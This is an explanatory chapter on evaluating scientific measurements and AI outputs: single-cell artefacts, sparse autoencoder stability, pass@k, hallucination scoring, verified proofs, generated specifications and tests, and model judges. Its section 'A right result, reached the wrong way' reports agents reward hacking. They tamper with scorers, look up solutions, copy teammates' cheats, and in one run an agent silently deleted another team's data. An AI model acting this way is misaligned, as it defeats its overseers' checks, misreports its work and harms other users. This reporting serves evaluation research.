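*Neuronal ambient RNA contamination causes misinterpreted and masked cell types* (2022) found stray RNA from neurons in every type of glia, the brain's supporting cells, unless researchers had physically separated the glia from neurons. The same contamination distinguished some neuronal types that earlier studies had named. Cells previously labeled "immature oligodendrocytes" proved to be contaminated glia. After removing the contamination computationally, the researchers found a rare type of precursor cell that most earlier studies of the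 adult human brain had missed.

*APOE and TREM2 regulate amyloid responsive microglia in Alzheimer’s disease* describes a simpler check, which is to search each cluster for genes that mark other cell types. Of seven clusters of apparent microglia, the brain's immune cells, three had markers of another type: oligodendrocytes in one, astrocytes in another and neurons in the third. Cells in those clusters also tended to contain more RNA and more active genes than the rest, as one would expect if each measurement mixed material from two cells.

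Measuring can also create a pattern. *Dissection of artifactual and confounding glial signatures by single-cell sequencing* found that breaking up brain tissue with enzymes switches on an abnormal set of genes, most of all in microglia, and that this pattern is common in published data.

A silhouette score would not reveal such errors, because contaminated cells do differ from clean ones in the data. Clustering random subsets would reproduce the errors every time, and another laboratory using the same enzymes might reproduce them too. The researchers found the artefacts because they knew which genes belong to which cells and could prepare the tissue differently.

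Biologists also disagree about the maps they draw of these data. Two popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, reduce thousands of measurements per cell to a position on a page, which must distort the data. For example, a flat map can place three equally different cell types at equal distances from one another, but not four. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) found the distortions so extensive that they consider the maps counterproductive for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that this conclusion rests on inadequate measures. They agree that the maps don't preserve distances, but argue that they provide useful information when measured by whether cells keep their neighbours and stay with their own class.

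Both sides can be right about what they measured, so it matters what a biologist infers from the map. It is fairly safe to infer that two cells are neighbours, but not that two cell types are closely related because their clusters lie side by side. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* repeats earlier warnings against the second inference. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* adds that the maps can exaggerate differences between clusters and suggest paths of development that don't exist.

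### Features that change when researchers retrain

A similar problem has come up in research on how language models work. As a model processes text, it turns each word or word fragment into long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rebuild each activation vector **x** from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

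Each direction **d**<sub>*j*</sub> is called a "feature". Researchers interpret features by reading the texts that activate them. One feature may respond to percentages and another to legal citations. Many hoped that these features would be the concepts the model itself uses.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 features and saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. An algorithm paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if the autoencoder weights that detect it and the weights that rebuild activations from it both gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees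 or less).

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of those unique features had clear interpretations, so a feature that is easy to describe may still not appear in another autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Hennig, and von Luxburg and colleagues, hold a similar view of clusters.

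Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give a more favourable picture in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, again changing only the starting weights. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. The unstable features mattered little, since removing four times as many of them as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only the directions **d**<sub>*j*</sub>, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

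The unstable features also had more in common than one-to-one matching suggests, because those from different runs covered much the same region of the activation space. Two pairs of axes can describe the same plane even if no axis in one pair lines up with an axis in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which some true features lay in a shared plane. Those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others nearly always did. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

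Artificial data also allow an external test, because the researchers know the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. All four were about equal when judged by reconstruction alone, each explaining about 71 per cent of the variation. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

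On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fit the features, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour. Such close scores are a serious problem for those measures, but they don't prove that ordinary training learns nothing, because in one of the restricted versions each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for considerable learning.

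Stability did better on a related test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, automatic descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Stability also involves a trade-off. In their comparison, an older autoencoder design had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83 per cent of the variation, compared with 89 per cent for the main design.

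*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders need far more data to learn reproducible features than to reconstruct activations well. The study compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data from the model Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, or word fragments. With 5 million tokens, one design reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its features matched the reference's by a strict criterion. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. More data may not close the gap entirely, since in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

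All these experiments used small or older models, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as autoencoders grew, so there is little reason to expect better agreement on the largest current models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, recommends reporting stability across random seeds alongside reconstruction. Someone who only needs to rebuild activations can probably use any of the dictionaries. But someone who wants to claim that a model has a feature for deception should retrain the autoencoder several times to see whether that feature returns, then test whether changing it alters the model's behavior.

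## Generated answers, code and actions that can be checked mechanically

A language model can word a decision letter in many acceptable ways, but a program can check some of its other outputs, such as a number, a piece of code or a proof. A program can also check the records left by an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools over many steps, for instance by running commands or editing files. Each of these outputs passes or fails, as a payment from the invented benefits office's entitlement program does. The share of passes over a sample of tasks supports a statistical claim about the model, with confidence bounds that work as they do for a classifier. The claim covers only the kind of task in the sample.

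Suppose the fictional office gives its language model three more jobs. It answers staff questions about payments, writes changes to the entitlement program and, as an agent, corrects claimants' records. Four kinds of mechanical check could apply to this work:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the recorded one | The reasoning, and whether the recorded answer is right |
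| Running tests | The program gives the expected outputs for the tested inputs | All other inputs, and whether the expected outputs are right |
| Proof checking | The statement follows from the axioms and definitions | Whether the statement is the one people meant |
| Inspecting the final state | The files or records end up as required | What the agent did on the way, and changes nobody looked for |

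Answer matching usually takes the least work, but somebody has to decide which answers count as the same. At the office, a claimant with an income of 301 should get 449.50. A script that compares characters rejects the correct answer "449.5", while one that compares numbers accepts it. In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ignored only differences in spacing and line endings, and left out problems with more than one valid output. Matching can also accept an answer that the model reached by luck or through errors that cancel out, as with the tax program that counted Bob's exemption twice.

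### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a task on one try and fail it on the next. Researchers summarise repeated tries with two measures. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

The first is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, and the second is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each try has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is 99.999999 per cent, but the chance that all eight succeed is only 43 per cent.

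In practice *p* is unknown. An evaluator who has run a task *n* times and seen *c* successes can instead count the groups of *k* tries that those runs contain:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 9 successes in 10 runs, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contain no failure, so the second estimate is 0.2. Putting the observed 0.9 into *p*<sup>8</sup> would give 0.43, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average when there are few runs.

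The chance of at least one success in several tries is the right measure when a reliable check can pick out a successful try and the failures do little harm. A mathematician with a proof checker can throw away seven failed proofs and keep the eighth. The measure also suits a security team testing whether an attacker could break in, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. But if every output goes into use, the user needs all of them to be right. If an agent corrects the records of eight claimants, with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one record is wrong.

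Both formulas describe a single task, and an average over many tasks can mislead. A model that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90 per cent, but both measures stay at 90 per cent however many tries it gets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a set of 10 long cyberattack scenarios, the model succeeded in 59 per cent of tries on average and at least once on 9 of the 10. A defender should probably worry more about the 9 out of 10, since it shows how many of the attacks the model can complete at all.

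### When guessing pays

A check that marks answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason language models state falsehoods confidently.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has rarely or never seen. If a fifth of such facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect the model to get at least about a fifth of them wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to decline to answer. But developers compare their models on benchmarks, and nearly all the popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining.

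Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* points from answering and none from declining, so it should answer even if *p* is 1 per cent. Now charge *c* points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, set *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t*, which gives

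$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For a confidence threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. The expected score from answering is then 0.2 points for a model that is 80 per cent sure and −0.6 points for one that is 60 per cent sure. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. The same calculation set the classifier's threshold for flagging a claim, but here the harm from errors is measured in points.

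OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors worked, published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column applies the 3-point charge to them:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without a charge | Score with 3 points off per error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |

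Under ordinary marking, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty for wrong answers, both score lower than a model that declines every question. This comparison is a little unfair because their instructions didn't mention a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold so that a model can act on it.

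Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, replied in *The Conversation* (2025) that users would abandon a chatbot that declined perhaps 30 per cent of their questions, and that estimating confidence takes extra computing. He accepted that the computing could be worthwhile where errors are expensive. His objection seems fair for consumer products, but it mainly supports choosing *t* to fit the use. A quiz app might set it at 20 per cent, a penalty of a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, and the benefits office at 95 per cent, a penalty of 19 points. A harder problem is that the rule, like the classifier's threshold, works only if the model's confidence is calibrated.

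In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. Only three models in the first results scored above zero, so the rest gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. That fits the view that models guess too readily, but it doesn't show that the scoring of earlier benchmarks caused the guessing.

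### A proof that a machine has checked

A machine-checked proof meets the strictest of these standards, because it covers every case of the statement and doesn't depend on trusting whoever wrote it. Lean, the best-known system for this among mathematicians, is a programming language for writing statements and proofs in full detail. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, definitions or earlier results.

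On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, together with a version in Lean. In a unique game, each of many variables takes one of *k* values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The problem is to distinguish games in which some choice of values satisfies at least a share 1 − *ε* of the constraints from games in which no choice satisfies more than a share *δ*. According to the conjecture, for any *ε* and *δ* above zero, there is a *k* that makes this problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

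According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the result also implies that for many other optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

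Answer matching would not have worked here because there was no known answer to match. Someone can rely on the Lean version without following the construction if they check that the final statement, and the definitions of a unique game and of NP-hardness behind it, match what Khot proposed, and that the proof doesn't assume any extra axioms. These checks take much less work than refereeing the proof, and the conjecture's statement has been widely known for 24 years.

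A specification for the office's entitlement program has no such history, and small details of the language can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, dividing one natural number by another discards the remainder, so 301/2 is 150. If somebody wrote the payment rule in natural numbers, the kernel would accept a proof that the claimant with an income of 301 should receive 450, when the correct payment is 449.50.

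### Specifications that models write

If models also write the specifications, those specifications need to be evaluated too, and even an exact checker isn't enough to establish their quality. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TLA+, a language for specifying systems in which many things happen at once, such as a group of servers. A tool called a model checker visits every state that such a system can reach under given settings and reports whether any violates a stated property.

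The benchmark contains 403 specifications from public projects with the settings needed to run the checker. For the main test, Bisharat and colleagues chose 100 and gave six models an English description of each. A model's output had to be valid TLA+ and then pass the checker with the original settings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ 87 per cent of the time and passed 16 per cent of the time. The pass rate for the three strongest models together depended heavily on what counted as correct:

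| What counts as correct | Share of 300 outputs |
| --- | --- |
| Passes the checker when the model is given the names that the settings use (a separate set of outputs) | 18.7% |
| Passes the checker when the model sees only the description | 10.0% |
| Also moves beyond its starting state and satisfies a property about behaviour | 4.0% |
| Passes the checker, but fails once "true" replaces the property checked | 1.7% |

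The 10 per cent figure is partly too low because a model that calls a constant "Hrs" when the settings use another name fails even if its design is sound. Mismatches of this kind made up 64 per cent of the failures. The figure is also partly too high because 18 of the 30 outputs that passed did so almost trivially. Nine described a system that never leaves its starting state, and nine satisfied only a check on data types.

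The 1.7 per cent figure is harder to interpret because a meaningful specification can easily fail this test, since a system that satisfies a real property would normally satisfy "true" as well. Twelve of the 30 passes also counted as failures only because the test does not apply to the kind of property they satisfied. The drop from 10 to 4 per cent is better evidence that some specifications were empty. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones should do better, but their scores would still depend on which of these rules an evaluator chose.

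A generated specification can also describe what the program does instead of what it is required to do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, from October 2026, used 1,403 C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, 903 of them wrong. Three models received each problem statement with a program, without being told whether the program was right, and wrote a specification. A wrong program should fail a specification that is faithful to the problem.

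For all three models, only about a quarter of the wrong programs got a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful. The real share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't classify 303 of the 727 usable specifications that GPT-5.5 wrote for wrong programs, often because the specifications were complicated, and because they had turned off the models' extended reasoning. Wrong programs rarely passed, and only 33 did with GPT-5.5's specifications. In 27 of those cases GPT-5.5 had copied the program's mistake into the specification, and in the other 6 the specification was too loose to reveal it.

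Counting each successful verification as a good result makes such copying look like an improvement. On the 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed 36.6 per cent of the time when it was given only the code, but 25.2 per cent when it was also given the problem statement. One problem described a rhombus that grows by a layer of cells at each step, and the program used the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1 for the number of cells. The specification that repeated the formula passed immediately, while the one that followed the problem statement failed because the tools could not prove that the two descriptions agree. If the invented office used models to write postconditions for its entitlement program, it would do better to have them work from the statute before giving them any code, and to have a lawyer read the result.

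### Code that passes its tests

Most generated code comes with tests but no proof that it is correct, and passing weak tests can be poor evidence of correctness. Bisharat and colleagues cite EvalPlus, a project that added tests to standard coding problems. The extra tests lowered models' pass rates by up to about 19 percentage points and changed how the models ranked.

Trying again until the tests pass makes weak tests more harmful on hard tasks. Suppose each try produces a correct program with probability *a*, and with probability *b* a wrong program that the tests fail to catch. Among the programs that pass, the share that are wrong is

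$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If *b* is 5 per cent, about 5 per cent of the accepted programs are wrong on an easy task where *a* is 90 per cent, and half are wrong on a hard task where *a* is also 5 per cent. More tries make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't lower the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

A program can pass all its tests and still contain faults. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had agents rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. The agents turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, then wrote code until every test passed. The researchers fed the finished programs large amounts of random input and looked for crashes and endless loops. Some programs still failed, though less often than the human-written originals. The agents' programs had fewer memory errors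 but were more likely to hang. This method detects only crashes and hangs, so it would have missed wrong answers.

Developers increasingly have a model write the tests too, and if it works from the existing code, it may record what the code does, whether or not anybody intended it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to three scientific software projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests did not detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the version that lacked the fault. The researchers ran each test on both versions:

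| Result on the faulty version | Result on the version without the fault | Meaning | Share of tests, by project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Passes | The test reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | The test enforces the fault | 8.4–16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | The test doesn't distinguish the versions | 41.4–69.5% |
| Fails | Fails | The test is invalid | 15.9–37.0% |

In one case, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to a SciPy function produced an error. The generated test passed only if the call produced that error. A developer who later fixed the function would see the test fail and might suspect the fix.

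Test generators usually make this worse by keeping only tests that pass on the current code. This practice would discard the few tests that reveal a fault and keep those that enforce one. When Charoosaei and colleagues followed the enforcing tests through later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 per cent still enforced the fault at the end. The exact shares may not carry over to real bugs or stronger models, because the researchers inserted the faults automatically, chose changes that existing tests did not fully cover, and used a small model.

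A model that writes tests from the requirement avoids copying the code, but it has to work out the right outputs itself. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined faulty tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had written from function descriptions. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the expected output was wrong in 88.9 per cent of the faulty tests and the input was wrong in 11.1 per cent.

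Liang and colleagues tried to correct this weakness by training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote five tests for each problem from the problem statement alone. They checked the expected outputs against trusted solutions and counted how many known wrong programs the tests caught. Training raised the share of correct tests from 28.6 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of wrong programs caught rose only from 12.2 to 14.2 per cent. The test inputs could have caught about 25 per cent of the wrong programs if every expected output had been correct.

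A correct test can also be too easy to expose a wrong program. When Liang and colleagues stopped rewarding the model for catching wrong programs, its tests became even more accurate, but its inputs could expose fewer wrong programs than before training. For the office's entitlement program, a test with an income of zero is easy to get right but can't reveal an error in how the program reduces payments as income rises. Having a caseworker work out the right payment for a few awkward claims by hand would probably improve the tests more than generating another hundred.

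### A right result, reached the wrong way

An agent can break a rule during a task and still pass an inspection of the final state. Suppose the invented office asks its agent to correct a claimant's income, and a script confirms that the record now shows the right figure. The agent may have found that figure by opening the claimant's sister's file, or switched off an approval step that was slowing it down. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the record of an agent's reasoning, actions and the responses it received. Benchmarks such as τ-bench and OSWorld check the state of the system at the end of a task, which is better than reading the agent's final message but doesn't cover how the agent reached that state.

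Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a check in a way that defeats its purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a comparison of 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating covered tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It would have passed a check of the free space, but it deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

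| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

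Other evaluators define cheating differently. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts any action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited by the rules. It had a language model read the full record of each run, and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. These rates come from cybersecurity tasks, so they can't be ranked with Gray Swan's.

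Cheating, such as looking up published solutions, can inflate a score that depends only on results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reviewed how 22 models did on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Instructions that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

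Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. In the experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. The formulas for repeated trials assume that the trials are independent, so they don't apply to eight agents that share a record of their work.

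Some rules of conduct can be checked mechanically. The office could list the files and commands its agent may use for each task, and a program could compare the agent's log with that list. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one, because human inspectors and language models can both be unreliable at this. Such checks find only the violations that somebody anticipated. For example, the agent that deleted another team's files might have used only permitted commands.

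Even a low rate of cheating makes at least one case likely over enough runs. If an agent cheated independently in 0.8 per cent of runs at the office, the chance of completing 100 runs without any cheating would be 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 45 per cent. The office would need to check the agent's conduct in every run, including those that left the claimant's record correct.

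## Generated output with many acceptable answers

A script can check that a decision letter from the invented benefits office gives the right amount, but nobody can list every acceptable letter in advance. "You will receive 450 a month" and "We will pay you 450 each month" are equally good, and so is a longer letter that explains the calculation. Huo and colleagues call correctness in such cases "distributional rather than point-valued". What is acceptable can also depend on the reader, since a claimant and a lawyer may need different explanations of the same decision.

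A fluent letter can still be wrong. Suppose the office grants 450 a month provisionally while it waits for a payslip, and the language model writes "We have approved your claim for 450 a month". The sentence is clear and polite and gives the right sum, but the claimant will think the decision is final.

### Requirements that can conflict

A correct letter has to meet several requirements at once:

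| Requirement | Question about the letter | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | Are its statements true? | It gives 60 days to appeal when the law allows 30 |
| Faithfulness to the source | Does the claim file support it? | It gives a reason that is not in the file |
| Completeness | Does it include what the claimant needs? | It leaves out the right to appeal |
| Instructions followed | Is it what the caseworker asked for? | It is in English when she asked for Spanish |
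| Policy respected | Does it keep to the office's rules? | It names the neighbour who reported the claimant |

If a model writes letters that must meet five requirements, and it meets each one 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 86 per cent of its letters meet all five.

Sometimes no letter can meet all of these requirements. If a clerk typed an income of 300 into the file when the claimant earns 200, a letter that is faithful to the file explains a payment of 450, but the correct payment is 500. Completeness conflicts with instructions if the caseworker wants at most 80 words and the reasons take 150, and with policy if the full reason for a decision includes the neighbour's report. The office has to decide which requirement takes priority before anyone grades a letter, or each grader will decide differently.

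Even a single requirement is hard to measure consistently. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2 per cent. Within three hours OpenAI had changed the figure to 2 per cent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent, so the change evidently came from the measurement.

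### Comparing a whole collection with real data

Developers of image generators have long had a similar problem, because a program that invents faces has no right face to produce. They can compare a large collection of generated images with a large collection of real ones. A common measure is the Fréchet inception distance, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. A network that has learned to classify photographs turns each image into 2,048 numbers describing its content. The evaluator computes the average *μ* of these numbers and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how they vary together, for the real images (*r*) and the generated ones (*g*). The distance is

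$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

With only one number per image, this becomes (*μ*<sub>*r*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*g*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (*σ*<sub>*r*</sub> − *σ*<sub>*g*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, where *σ* is the standard deviation. If both collections average 0.5, but the real images have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the generated ones 0.05, the distance is 0.0225 because the generated images are too much alike. A distance of zero means the averages and covariances match, which a program could also achieve by copying the real images.

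Another approach is to ask how probable the model makes real images that it has not seen before. This is the model's likelihood, and it seems natural to expect that a model with a high likelihood also produces good images. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) that the two can come apart. Take a good model with probability density *p*(*x*), and build a new one that uses it 1 per cent of the time and otherwise outputs noise with density *q*(*x*). Then

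$$\ln\big(0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\big) \;\ge\; \ln p(x) - \ln 100 \;\approx\; \ln p(x) - 4.6.$$

For images with thousands of pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by hundreds or more, so a loss of 4.6 is barely noticeable, even though 99 per cent of the new model's images are noise. Conversely, a program that stores and reproduces its training images makes perfect pictures but gives new real images a very low probability.

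The office can't tell from measures of a whole collection whether a particular letter is right. If a clerk put every letter in the wrong envelope, the collection would be exactly the same, but every claimant would receive someone else's decision.

### Similarity to a reference text

The office could instead have a caseworker write a model letter for each test claim and measure how closely the generated one resembles it. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with one or more reference translations. A simpler measure divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts.

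Suppose the caseworker wrote "We have approved your claim and will pay you 450 a month". A letter that changes only 450 to 540 shares 11 of the 12 words and scores 92 per cent. "Your application succeeded, so you get 450 monthly" is right but scores only 30 per cent. More references, or a measure that compares meanings, would score the paraphrase more fairly. But changing one number barely alters the overall meaning of a letter, so a letter with the wrong sum could still score well.

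A reference can also be a large body of work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions much better than their concrete approaches. The comparison measures how well the models anticipate what a research community will publish, but a good idea that nobody published that year counts against them.

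### Preferences and rubrics

People often find it easier to say which of two letters is better than to score each out of ten. Evaluators therefore collect pairwise preferences and report how often one model's output wins. A win doesn't show that the output is acceptable, because both letters may state the wrong sum. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If one caseworker ranks three letters A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

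A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for grading each one. If the office gives one point for each of its five requirements, a letter with the wrong sum can still score 80 per cent. The office would do better to require every letter to be accurate, faithful and consistent with policy, and to use points only for the other requirements.

Rubrics make grades easier to explain, but it is harder to show that they make grades better. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared a model judge that used a rubric with a baseline judge by checking both against human rankings of the same work. The analysis used only pairs that the two judges ranked in opposite orders, since the other pairs can't show which judge is closer to human judgment. The human rankings agreed with the rubric judge on 63 per cent of these pairs. If neither judge were closer, a split at least this uneven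 would still occur about 11 per cent of the time, so the evidence for the rubric is weak.

### How a model judge works

Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly give the rubric to a language model. At the invented office, this could work as follows:

1. Software puts the claim file, the decision, the letter and the rubric into a prompt and asks for a grade in a fixed format.
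2. The judge returns a pass or fail for each criterion, perhaps with reasons.
3. Software extracts the grades and combines them by a rule that the office has chosen.
4. Caseworkers grade a random sample of the same letters without seeing the judge's grades.
5. The office compares the two sets of grades, separately for the letters that caseworkers called good and bad.

Studies often summarise the comparison with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected from how often each grader gives each grade, then

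$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If caseworkers rate 90 per cent of letters as good, a judge that passes every letter agrees with them 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa is 0, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Model judges can agree closely with people on a narrow question. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests chatbots that act as companions, had people label 390 dialogues as safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with those labels with a kappa of 0.95, Gemini 3.8 Flash with 0.84 and GPT-4o with 0.78. Claude Sonnet 5 called 18.65 per cent of the dialogues unsafe, and people called 17.27 per cent unsafe. The choice of judge still affected the results for one chatbot, where people called 44 per cent of the dialogues unsafe and the judges' figures ranged from 37 to 46 per cent.

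Model judges tend to agree less with human labels where people disagree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used two model judges to classify how chatbots respond when a user disputes what they said. Each judge matched about 82 per cent of 320 human labels, with a kappa of 0.67. For labels of what happened to the disputed claim, kappa was 0.52 for one judge and 0.40 for the other, and the two human annotators also agreed least on these labels. As with disputed labels for a classifier, a low score here may reflect disagreement about the right label rather than errors by the judge.

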